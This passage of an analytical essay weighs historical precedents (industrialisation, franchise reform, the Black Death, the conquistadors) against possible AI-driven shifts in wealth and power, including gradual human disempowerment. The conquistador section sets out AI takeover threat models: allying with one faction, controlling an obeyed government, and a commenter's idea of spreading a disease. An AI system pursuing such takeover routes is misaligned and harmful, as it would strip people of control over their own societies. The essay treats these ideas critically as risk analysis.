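Allen explains both phases with a model of the whole economy. New technology made machines and buildings more valuable, so the rate of profit doubled. Property owners did most of the saving, and higher profits gave them more to invest. Investment did not catch up with what the new technology required until the middle of the century. After that, wages rose along with productivity. In this account the pause was part of industrialisation, because the profits paid for the machines that later made workers more productive.

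*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes much of this. Crafts calculates that output per worker rose by 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and points out that Allen's own price index implies wage growth of 18%, not 12%. These corrections cut the gap between output growth and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21.

Crafts's more important objection is about prices. Workers spent their wages on food and rent, but British factories made goods such as cotton cloth, which were becoming much cheaper and often went abroad. Wages could therefore buy only a little more bread and still keep up with the value of what workers produced. The labour share depends on wages relative to that value, and Crafts finds that the share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it fell to 44%. Profits took a larger share of national income,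 but mostly at the expense of landowners.

Economists such as Carl Benedikt Frey have used the Engels' pause as a warning about AI. Crafts replies that anyone who wants a historical example of technology sharply reducing the labour share "must look elsewhere". But he agrees with Allen that living standards rose very slowly. By 1820, after 50 years of famous inventions, real wages had risen by less than 12%. Crafts considers this a fairly good result, because in earlier times such fast population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter.

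Workers also tried to improve their position by organising. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, largely lifted the ban in 1824, and gave unions full legal status only in 1871. Allen's model reproduces both phases, including the wage growth after 1840, without including unions. Unions may still have mattered, since a model can fit the totals and leave out a real cause.

### Why elites extended the vote

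Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of parliament of their own. Parliament gave more people the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. This is puzzling, because the people who already had power could expect new voters to tax them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Elites gave poor people the vote rather than a promise of money because the vote is harder to take back. A promise of money would not have been credible, since elites would still control taxes and could stop paying as soon as the danger had passed.

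Their model makes this precise. In any year there is a probability *q* that the poor are able to revolt. If they do, they take over the economy's capital, but the fighting destroys part of it and the elite loses everything. Some invented numbers show how the choice works:

- An ordinary person earns 10 a year if the elite pays no benefits, and 18 if it pays the highest benefits that the economy can support.
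- After a revolution, that person would get about 17 every year.
- If a revolt is possible in only one year in ten (*q* = 0.1), the elite will pay benefits in only about one year in ten. Its promise is worth an average of about 11 a year, so the poor would rather revolt.
- With the vote, the poor majority sets taxes and gets 18 every year. This is better than revolution, and the elite keeps its property.

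With these numbers, benefits alone would prevent a revolution only if a revolt were possible in at least seven years out of eight (*q* = 0.875). This implies that well-organised workers may be less likely to win the vote, because a constant threat of revolt makes the elite's promises of benefits believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

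Acemoglu and Robinson also consider other explanations. Elites may have come to believe in wider voting rights, parties may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for change. They think all of these contributed, but that the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the idea on the reform of 1832. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across England rioted, in many places smashing the threshing machines that had replaced their winter work. Most of these Swing riots happened between two general elections, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.

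Places with more riots nearby swung further towards pro-reform candidates. The simplest estimates suggest that the riots explain about half of the national swing. Since riots might have been more common where people already wanted reform, Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, near where the riots began, as an instrument. News and rioters spread along the roads, so places that were quicker to reach had more unrest. This method gives effects large enough to explain the entire swing. As a further check, the riots did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830.

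This is strong evidence that fear changed votes, but it fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model less well than it first appears. The 1832 reform raised the electorate to only 4–6% of the population, and the labourers who had rioted still could not vote. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor in the minority does not make the elite's promise of redistribution credible, because the elite can still stop paying. The later reforms of 1867 and 1884 fit the model better.

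The link to industrialisation is also weaker than the dates suggest. The Swing riots were rural, although unrest in industrial areas in May 1832 helped force the bill through. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, a separate study of the 1832 vote by Aidt and Franck, found only limited support for modernisation theory, the idea that economic development itself brings democracy. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2021) argues that the reform was part of an effort to limit the power of the Crown, which made people more willing to accept professional police forces, so on this account democracy and state repression increased together.

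The state's role changed greatly after the franchise widened. England began to build a national system of elementary schools in 1870, and taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Income inequality, which had been rising for decades, fell sharply between 1871 and 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the fall to both redistribution and a growing number of skilled workers, so voting rights were probably not the only cause.

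### The plough and women's work

A tool can also change family roles. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had pushed women out of farm work. Men and women could both farm with a hoe, but controlling a plough and the animals that pulled it took more upper-body strength and was harder to combine with looking after small children. Men came to work in the fields and women at home, and people came to see this as natural.

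In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that people whose ancestors used the plough hold less equal views about gender today, and that women in these groups are less likely to have paid jobs, run businesses or enter politics. Societies with unequal norms might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so they used crops as an instrumental variable, because the plough helps much more with some crops than with others. Mayshar and colleagues, who borrow the classification, list wheat, barley and rye as suited to the plough, and sorghum and some kinds of millet as unsuited to it.

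The most striking evidence comes from the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Few of them can ever have used a plough, but among those who grew up in the same country, under the same laws, the ones with plough-using ancestors held less equal views on gender roles. This suggests that parents pass the norms on, and that a culture can last centuries longer than the work that produced it. It does not show that ancestry fixes anyone's views, since the results are averages and gender roles have changed enormously in many former plough societies.

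### How long the changes took, and whether people could undo them

| Technology | Time taken | Early winners | Early losers | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | About 5,000 years from the first crops to the first states | Rulers and officials | Farmers who paid tax on grain | Families could leave a state, but a large population could not go back to foraging |
| Printing | About 80 years from the first press to the first wave of Protestant cities | Printers, merchants, reformers | Catholic clergy | Rulers could reverse a conversion, but could not easily get rid of printing |
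| Industrial machinery | About 60 years of slow wage growth, and over a century before most working men could vote | Factory owners | Artisans, factory workers | Parliament could change laws on unions, food prices and voting, but giving up machines would have made the country poorer |
| The plough | Centuries or more, with effects still visible | Men | Women | Norms could change, but slowly |

These durations depend a lot on when one starts counting. Nearly 70 years passed between Gutenberg's first press and Luther's protest. About a third of German-speaking cities then became Protestant in only 13 years, because printers and readers were already there. A technology can spread for decades without much visible effect on power or belief and then make rapid change possible. The same could be true of AI, which is spreading much faster than the press did.

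People found it easier to reverse a change in institutions than to give up the technology behind it. Many Austrian cities had become Protestant by 1560, and the Catholic authorities won them back within a few decades. Suppressing the press would have been much harder, because many universities were outside the Church's control and the Church was one of the printers' best customers. Removing individual printers would not have worked either. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth*, a study of more than 7,000 printing firms, found that when an owner died early, the firm's output fell but new competitors moved into the city.

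Farming and industrial machinery come closest to what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call practically irreversible change, because populations grew until they depended on them. The best time to turn back was at the beginning, when few people depended on the new methods, but nobody then could have known their later effects, such as the taxation that followed farming.

Makrehchi takes hope from this history, concluding that every disruptive technology so far eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. That may be true, but the process often took longer than a human life. Someone who started work in an English mill in 1780 would probably have died before wages caught up with output, and almost certainly before mill workers could vote.

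## Did past transformations depend on disease and violence?

Many of the largest transfers of wealth and power in history followed an epidemic or a war, though printing presses and factory machines changed societies without mass death. If those transfers depended on mass death, AI that physically harms nobody might change society much less than the social pathways suggest. The best-documented case is the Black Death, a plague outbreak that reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed around 40% of Europe's people within about five years.

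### Wages and serfdom after the Black Death

The plague killed people but left land, livestock and buildings untouched. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) also shows that death rates varied almost at random. About 80% of people died in Trento, Italy, but only 45% in nearby Verona, and a city's death rate was unrelated to its size or trade connections. So if hard-hit places later developed differently, the plague is a likely reason.

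With fewer workers for the same amount of land, employers had to compete for them. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled building workers rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350. English real wages first fell by about 20%, because crops went unharvested and prices jumped, but then rose until the mid-1400s. In Spain, wages and output per person fell until about 1400. Spain had plenty of land and few people even before the plague, so losing more people mainly damaged farming and trade.

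Governments tried to hold wages down. England limited them from 1349 and France from 1351, while Florence fined farm workers who left to look for better jobs. The English limits worked for about a decade. After that, workers could earn so much more elsewhere that it was worth risking the fine. Some cities competed for migrants. Orvieto, in central Italy, offered them citizenship and ten years without taxes or military service.

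Serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land and obliged them to provide labour or payments, was common across western Europe in 1300 but was declining sharply by 1500. In eastern Europe, lords introduced or tightened it after 1500. Many scholars attribute the decline in the west to the plague, but Jedwab and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear.

Scarce labour has two opposite effects. It lets workers demand more, but, as the economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970, it also gives landowners a stronger reason to use force, because free workers have become expensive. The result depends on whether workers have somewhere to go and whether lords can stop them from leaving. Peasants in western Europe had more towns to escape to and, in the historian Robert Brenner's account, better-organised villages. Lords in eastern Europe faced weaker resistance and later made money by selling grain to the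 west. The east may also have lost a smaller share of its people, since recorded death rates were lower in its cities.

Egypt shows even more clearly that the same disease could have a different effect. Its farms depended on irrigation systems that needed constant maintenance. After the plague the systems fell into disrepair, harvests shrank, and real wages in Cairo fell.

Politics also affected who suffered. Many Christians blamed Jews for the plague. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities, and about half of these cities killed or expelled their Jewish residents. In the Holy Roman Empire, the violence was worse in cities that were ruled by bishops or governed themselves than in lands ruled by the emperor or the major princes. One explanation is that where several authorities competed for power, none had enough interest in protecting the Jewish community.

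### Scheidel's case for violence

The historian Walter Scheidel turned cases like the Black Death into a general argument in *The Great Leveler* (2017). In Scheidel's account, stability has favoured inequality in societies as different as ancient Egypt and Victorian England, and only four kinds of violent shock have greatly reduced it:

- **Epidemics** make workers scarce and land cheap.
- **State collapse** takes away the offices and protection that made the elite rich.
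- **Revolutions** seize property. Most peasant revolts failed, and even the French Revolution had a modest effect compared with the communist revolutions in Russia and China.
- **Wars** reduce inequality if they mobilise a whole society, as the two world wars did.

In *What Tames Inequality?*, an extract published by History News Network, Scheidel explains that the world wars destroyed property, disrupted trade and led governments to tax the rich very heavily. The wars also helped bring about other institutional changes, including wider voting rights, stronger trade unions and a larger welfare state.

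Past falls in economic inequality did broadly coincide with disease and violence. Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, finds only two long periods of falling inequality in seven centuries of western data. During the first, which included the Black Death, the wealth share of the richest tenth of Europeans fell from 65–70% in the early 1300s to about 50% by 1450. In the second, the world wars and the Great Depression reduced their share from about 90% to 60%.

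Scheidel allows for exceptions. In Stanford FSI's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, he says that redistribution has "almost universally" required violence. One exception is the United States in the 1930s, where, according to VoxEU, the Depression and then the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, reduced inequality without a war. The Depression had no comparable effect in most other countries.

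### Why similar shocks had different effects

Alfani accepts that catastrophes can reduce inequality but objects to treating this as their general effect. The results varied, as measured by the Gini index, which runs from 0 if everyone owns the same amount to 1 if one person owns everything.

| Shock | Wealth inequality before | Wealth inequality afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Italy | Just over 0.70 | 0.62–0.63 |
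| Black Death, Toulouse | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Plague of 1630, northern Italy | Rising | Kept rising |
| Thirty Years' War (1618–48), Germany | Just under 0.68 | 0.62 in 1650, 0.59 in 1700 |

The plague of 1630 killed about 35% of northern Italians, not far short of the Black Death's toll, but it did less to spread land ownership, partly because inheritance had changed. In the 1340s, families usually divided an estate among several heirs. Many survivors ended up with more land than they could farm and sold some of it, and workers with higher wages could afford to buy. Rich families later protected their wealth with entails, legal arrangements that passed most of an estate to the next generation in one piece.

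Wages did not rise after the plague of 1630 either, because there was less work as well as fewer workers. Italian merchants were already losing business to northern Europe, and many responded to the plague by moving their money out of manufacturing and into land.

War usually increased inequality before the twentieth century, because governments paid for it with taxes that weighed most heavily on the poor. Around 1550, the poorest tenth of people in the Republic of Venice paid 5.4–6% of their income in tax, while the richest twentieth paid 3.9–4.4%. By 1914, western tax systems took a larger share from the rich, and the world wars pushed this much further. Britain's top rate of income tax rose from under 10% shortly before the First World War to 97.5% in 1945. Mass conscription helped the left argue that a state which conscripted workers should also tax the rich heavily.

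Inequality continued to fall until the mid-1970s, long after the fighting ended. Neither the financial crisis of 2008 nor Covid-19 reversed its later rise. The richest tenth of Americans received 43.9% of income in 2010 and 45.6% in 2021.

Alfani's evidence shows that a shock alone is not enough to reduce inequality, but not that peaceful reform would have reduced it as much. Scheidel also recognises that institutions matter, and argues that the Black Death could reduce inequality only where there were markets for labour and land. The two disagree mainly about how much of the fall in inequality the catastrophe caused.

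Scheidel's argument also applies only to falls in inequality. Inequality has often risen without catastrophe, through inheritance, taxation and the growth of states. History therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI could concentrate wealth peacefully, but more reason to doubt that it would peacefully make wealth much more equal. People can, however, become healthier and richer without becoming more equal.

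### The conquistadors as a precedent

Small groups have sometimes taken control of large societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three such cases to challenge the assumption that a group must be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. If that assumption is wrong, an AI system, or a few people who control one, might not need an overwhelming lead.

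Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later, he had conquered the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire in the 1530s with even fewer Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had captured key Indian Ocean ports for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo thinks that better technology and strategy explain much of this success, even though the technological lead was not always large.

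The conquerors also relied on local people. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, gave Cortés thousands of soldiers. Pizarro arrived as two brothers were finishing a civil war over the Inca throne. Each conqueror took the ruler hostage and for a while gave orders through him. By analogy, an AI system might not need its own army if it could ally with one side in a political conflict or control a government that people already obeyed.

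One objection is that past conquests depended heavily on disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy in the fall of the Aztec capital. A reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that the AI equivalent would be a system that spreads a disease to which it is immune, which would be a physical catastrophe. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, so it could not be essential. The reader answered that Afonso had mostly captured trading ports, not civilisations.

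The order of events in Mexico partly supports both sides. Cortés made his alliances, entered the capital and captured its ruler before smallpox arrived. But the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in 1520, and Cortés took the city only after the epidemic. In Peru, disease may have caused the political division, since many historians think an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and so led to the civil war. Alliances and hostages could give a small group a lot of influence, but neither case shows that the group could have kept it without disease and a great deal of killing.

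Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

### What analogies can prove

Kokotajlo's cases show that small groups can win, but not how often they do. In 1528 the Spaniard Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four are known to have returned to Spanish territory. An estimate of the odds would have to include failed expeditions like this one.

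Scheidel's method has a different weakness. He looks at what came before every large fall in inequality, which is a reasonable way to test whether violence is *necessary* for equality. However, war and plague were so common in pre-industrial Europe that almost any social change would have followed one of them. Two long declines, both in western countries, are also very few cases to base a law on.

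Social change can also cause violence. Printing, for example, helped spread the religious divisions behind later wars. The economist Branko Milanovic has argued that high domestic inequality helped cause the First World War. If so, the war was not simply an outside shock that made societies more equal. The Black Death is better evidence in this respect, because the deaths were nearly random.

Fisher and Severini warn against fitting one model to very different parts of history. In their example, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a standard growth curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has since passed 90%. His forecast was too low even though the spread of one technology is far easier to measure than the causes of revolutions.

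The most important difference between AI and the historical cases may be its effect on the value of human labour. The Black Death made workers scarce. Factories needed many workers and the world wars needed millions of soldiers, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. An AI system that can do a person's job has the opposite effect, as if the population had grown by millions of workers who need no food or wages. A larger workforce can still make a society richer by allowing more specialisation and trade. But the gains would not reach ordinary people as they did after 1348, when landlords had to outbid one another for harvest workers.

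### Competition and technological determinism

Societies can also change because they fear falling behind their rivals. Dafoe uses this competitive pressure to defend a version of **technological determinism**, the view that technology shapes society and develops partly beyond anyone's control. Critics usually use the term as an insult, pointing out that people invent technologies, choose among them and sometimes reject them. Dafoe argues that both views can be right at different scales. People's choices are easiest to see in a single town or company over a few years, while technology's influence is easiest to see across many societies over a long period.

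Dafoe calls the mechanism **military–economic adaptationism**. It works roughly like this:

1. Societies try different combinations of technology and social organisation.
2. Some combinations produce more wealth or military power.
3. Societies with weaker combinations copy the stronger ones, lose influence or suffer conquest.
4. The societies that remain become more alike, even though people made real choices at every step.

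Japan, for example, faced little foreign threat for two centuries, and its rulers could restrict trade and preserve the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. In 1853, American warships arrived and demanded access to its ports. After a short civil war, a new government abolished the samurai's privileges, introduced conscription and built railways and factories. Japanese leaders argued fiercely over these reforms, but they knew that countries that resisted the western powers without modern weapons had been defeated.

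Alfani describes something similar in early modern Europe. As armies became larger and more expensive, every state had to raise taxes to keep up with its neighbours, whether or not its economy was growing. Since the poor paid a higher share of their income in tax, military competition made societies more unequal, even in peacetime.

On this account, a social pathway may not need a catastrophe, though it may need a credible threat of one. Societies also have some choice, because rivals can agree to limits and a society under less pressure can more safely turn a technology down. Fisher and Severini note that people who think transformative AI is inevitable have a reason to race for it, which can help make the prediction come true.

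### Were the shocks necessary?

Large and lasting falls in wealth inequality may have depended on disease and violence, at least in the western countries with good records. The New Deal is a partial exception, though it took an economic disaster to bring it about. The case is much weaker for other kinds of transformation. The first states grew up over thousands of years of farming, and British elites extended the vote under the threat of revolution rather than after one.

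Some shocks may only have sped up changes that had already begun. There is now evidence that poorer English people were marrying late a century before the Black Death, which historians once thought had started north-western Europe's custom of late marriage. The custom let many women work for wages before they had children, and the shortage of workers after the plague may have strengthened it.

The best-supported conclusion is that the effects of shocks depended on institutions. The Black Death helped to free serfs where they could move to a town, and it made wealth more equal where families divided their land. In both cases it worked by changing who could bargain with whom. AI could also change bargaining power quickly, without killing anyone. But none of these cases shows a peaceful change as large and as fast as the one after the Black Death.

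## What happens to people's influence when their labour is no longer needed?

Landlords, employers and governments have had to take ordinary people into account partly because they needed those people's work, most visibly after the Black Death. If machines could do nearly all work, people might lose this kind of influence even if nobody tried to take it from them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed this worry into a general argument about AI. It has six claims:

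1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they supply the labour and thought that the systems need to function.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
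4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can lead to losses in the others.
6. If many systems drift at the same time, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the second claim. Someone who buys a coffee depends on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom work for their own benefit. The customer can pay because they also do work that somebody needs. An economy therefore cannot grow for long without feeding, training and paying people, though nobody designed this arrangement to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think this safeguard is easy to miss because no society has ever lacked it.

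Society's need for human labour has never been a very strong safeguard, and it did not protect the serfs of eastern Europe. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies which depended on human work have still committed terrible crimes. But they argue that such societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that a society run by machines might not collapse.

### How an economy could stop needing people

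The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed around 60% in the United States for more than a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. People therefore shape the economy both as workers and as customers, and most can be customers only because they earn wages.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. An accountant with a calculator still had to know which sums to do. AI can increasingly make that decision too, so displaced workers may not have more complicated jobs to move into.

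Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push companies towards AI, most obviously competition. Suppose a freight company has human managers approve every route, while its rival lets AI plan routes in seconds. If the AI's routes are usually better, the first company must copy its rival or lose customers, even if its owners would rather keep their managers.

AI is much easier to copy than human skill. A hospital that needs another radiologist has to find someone who trained for years, but a company can run another copy of an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Regulation also makes human labour more expensive, since employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for AI.

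The last pressure comes from expectations. If students and firms believe that AI will soon do most accounting, fewer students will study it and firms will spend less on training accountants. Some years later, good accountants will be scarce, and firms will need AI even if it is worse than they hoped. This **anticipatory disinvestment** can help make a prediction of automation come true.

Something close to this has happened at Anthropic. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires as its engineers relied more on Claude. Anthropic was responding mainly to what AI could already do, not to a forecast, and a company that builds AI is not typical. But the effect on training is similar, because people who never get a junior job cannot learn from it.

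One possible outcome is **relative disempowerment**, in which people remain well off, and may even become richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. A family's income might double while the economy grows a hundredfold, with most of the growth going to computing infrastructure for purposes that no person chose. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential.

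In **absolute disempowerment**, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. If data centre operators could pay far more than farmers for land and electricity, food might become unaffordable even as total output rose. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on if human customers had too little money to be worth serving. Entertainment could still be cheap and plentiful, since it would need little land.

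### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Workers might get little warning before their wages fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which wages first rise with automation and then lose most of their value.

In the model, all work consists of many small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, where cooking more meals is of little use unless someone can serve them.

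Automation affects wages in two ways. When machines cook more meals, waiters' work becomes more valuable. But the cooks who lost their jobs also look for work as waiters, which pushes waiters' wages down. The first effect is stronger when few tasks are automated, but the second overtakes it as fewer tasks are left for people.

Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens at 10/11, or about 91%. After that, another unit of labour adds no more to output than another unit of capital. The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to this case, with moderate complementarity between tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output and wages both start at 1.

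| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages more than quadruple before they start to fall, and then lose nearly 80% of their peak value while output keeps growing. When the tasks are made more strongly complementary, wages climb until machines do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

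These figures hold capital fixed. In practice, high profits would encourage people to build more machines, which would make workers scarce again. The path of wages therefore depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate this in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
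| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The last scenario shows that fast automation can cause a collapse even if it is never complete. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) draws the same conclusion from the model. The recovery comes only because investment catches up, and someone without savings would find it hard to wait nine years for it.

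The outlook for workers gets worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. In a simulation where minerals account for 10% of income, labour stops being scarce after 25 years even under business as usual. Using AI to speed up research, however, raises all incomes, including wages. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. Slowing automation would help workers too, but the amount of lost output would grow over time.

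The model shows how a collapse could happen but gives little idea of how likely one is. Nobody knows how complex the hardest human tasks are for a machine, and the 20-year and 5-year timelines come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

### Would people still own the capital?

In Korinek and Suh's model, one household represents the whole population and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household still becomes much richer because it owns all the output, which ends up growing by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario. A fall in wages is disastrous only for people who own little capital.

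In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson raises a similar objection to the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but expects them to keep owning capital, which AI would invest for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push these down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because companies can quickly build more of it. If they earned more than that, governments could take more than half of their wages in tax and give the money to people.

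Davidson concludes that economic power would probably become concentrated among the few people who own a lot of capital. This would be very bad for everyone else, but it would not disempower humanity as a whole.

Kulveit replied in the comments that it is hard to own a fair share of an economy during radical technological change, since the most valuable companies may be new ones. Property and taxes also depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people without wages would rely on the state more than they do now. Finally, people may not control money collected in their name. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and medieval kings did decide how to spend customs revenue, but today's king has almost no say.

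A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded one king and overthrew another. The kings' example shows that formal ownership can stop conferring power, but it is weaker evidence that this could happen peacefully.

Davidson also asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when it already protects everyone's property. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that people who lose their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. Wages protect people against theft, bad investments and hostile governments as shares do not.

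The same commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is now preparing to sell shares to the public, though early investors will already have made large gains. Another commenter replied that such restrictions would limit AI systems at least as much as people, so they do not explain how AI would come to own more than humans. The restrictions could still help a small group of people come to own more than everyone else.

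Davidson's argument seems stronger for humanity as a whole, and Kulveit's for most individuals. Whether AI systems or a few thousand strangers own the economy may make little practical difference to someone with no capital.

### What if a small part of the economy grew faster?

Some invented numbers show what would have to be true for humanity as a whole to lose economic control. Suppose that 1% of the world's capital is run without regard to what any person wants, and that it grows by 20% a year. People direct the other 99%, which grows by 5% a year. The two amounts are equal after *t* years, when

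0.01 × 1.20^t = 0.99 × 1.05^t

This gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.05), or about 34 years. By then, the capital people direct would be worth more than five times as much as at the start. After 50 years, they would direct only 11% of all capital. People would be getting richer as their share of control shrank, which might make the problem hard to take seriously.

The timing of the crossover depends far more on the gap between the growth rates than on the size of the initial share. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% delays the crossover by only about 17 years. If the capital that people direct grew by 15% a year, the crossover would take 108 years, and if it grew by 20%, the crossover would never happen.

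Davidson's point about AI investment advice therefore matters because good advice could close the gap in returns. People would still fall behind, though, if they spent much of what they earned. If people and AI-run businesses both earned 20% on their capital, and people spent three-quarters of their earnings, people's capital would grow by only 5%. An AI-run business that reinvested everything would overtake them even with the same returns.

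The calculation also assumes that some capital is outside human control and can keep its profits. Companies today have human owners, who can usually replace the managers or sell the business. Researchers disagree about whether humans could lose this control without misaligned AI. Growth of 20% a year for decades might also run into shortages of land, energy or minerals.

Taxation could delay or prevent the crossover. A 50% tax on the returns of the uncontrolled capital would cut its growth to 10% a year. If governments spent the revenue, the crossover would come after about 99 years instead of 34. If they invested it on people's behalf, the crossover would never come, and the uncontrolled share would level off at a third. Davidson suggests a policy of this kind, in which the state gives everyone money from AI taxes, requires them to invest it and lets them spend only the interest.

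Governments would have to find new things to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that taxes on labour are governments's largest source of revenue. They cite a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε describes how strongly taxable work responds to taxation. If ε is 1 and the labour share falls from 60% to 20%, the maximum falls from 37.5% of national income to about 17%.

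Irwin and colleagues propose a **token tax**, a surcharge on the small units of text that language models process. At a rate of 10%, a dollar's worth of tokens would generate ten cents in tax. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so companies could not avoid it simply by moving their profits to a low-tax country, and countries without AI companies would get some revenue.

The tax would apply to sales to final customers but not to sales between businesses. It could therefore replace lost revenue while people were still the main consumers, but it would miss a company that sold only to other companies and reinvested all its profits. Reinvested capital of this kind causes the problem in the calculation, so governments would also need to tax capital directly, and to remain willing to do so even if they no longer depended on their citizens' work.

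### What has happened to jobs so far

American employers still need a lot of workers. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that unemployment had been 4.5% a year earlier and that new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years.

The low unemployment rate partly reflects a smaller workforce. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but 178,000 people stopped working or looking for work. Retirement and stricter immigration policy have left fewer people competing for jobs. Hourly wages were 3% higher than a year before, the smallest rise in almost six years.

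None of this is strong evidence for or against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers do well until a large share of tasks is automated, so low unemployment now is equally compatible with a later collapse and with no collapse. A lasting fall in labour's share of income during rapid economic growth would be a much better sign that people were losing their economic importance.

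Layoffs are the most visible effect of AI on jobs, but they are difficult to count. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (International Business Times UK, 2026) explains that these are announcements, so some of the jobs may still exist. The count also leaves out companies that stopped hiring or did not replace people who left.

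Employers' explanations for layoffs can change quickly. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, only 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI has also created work. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above trend since 2022, though many may disappear once the buildings are finished.

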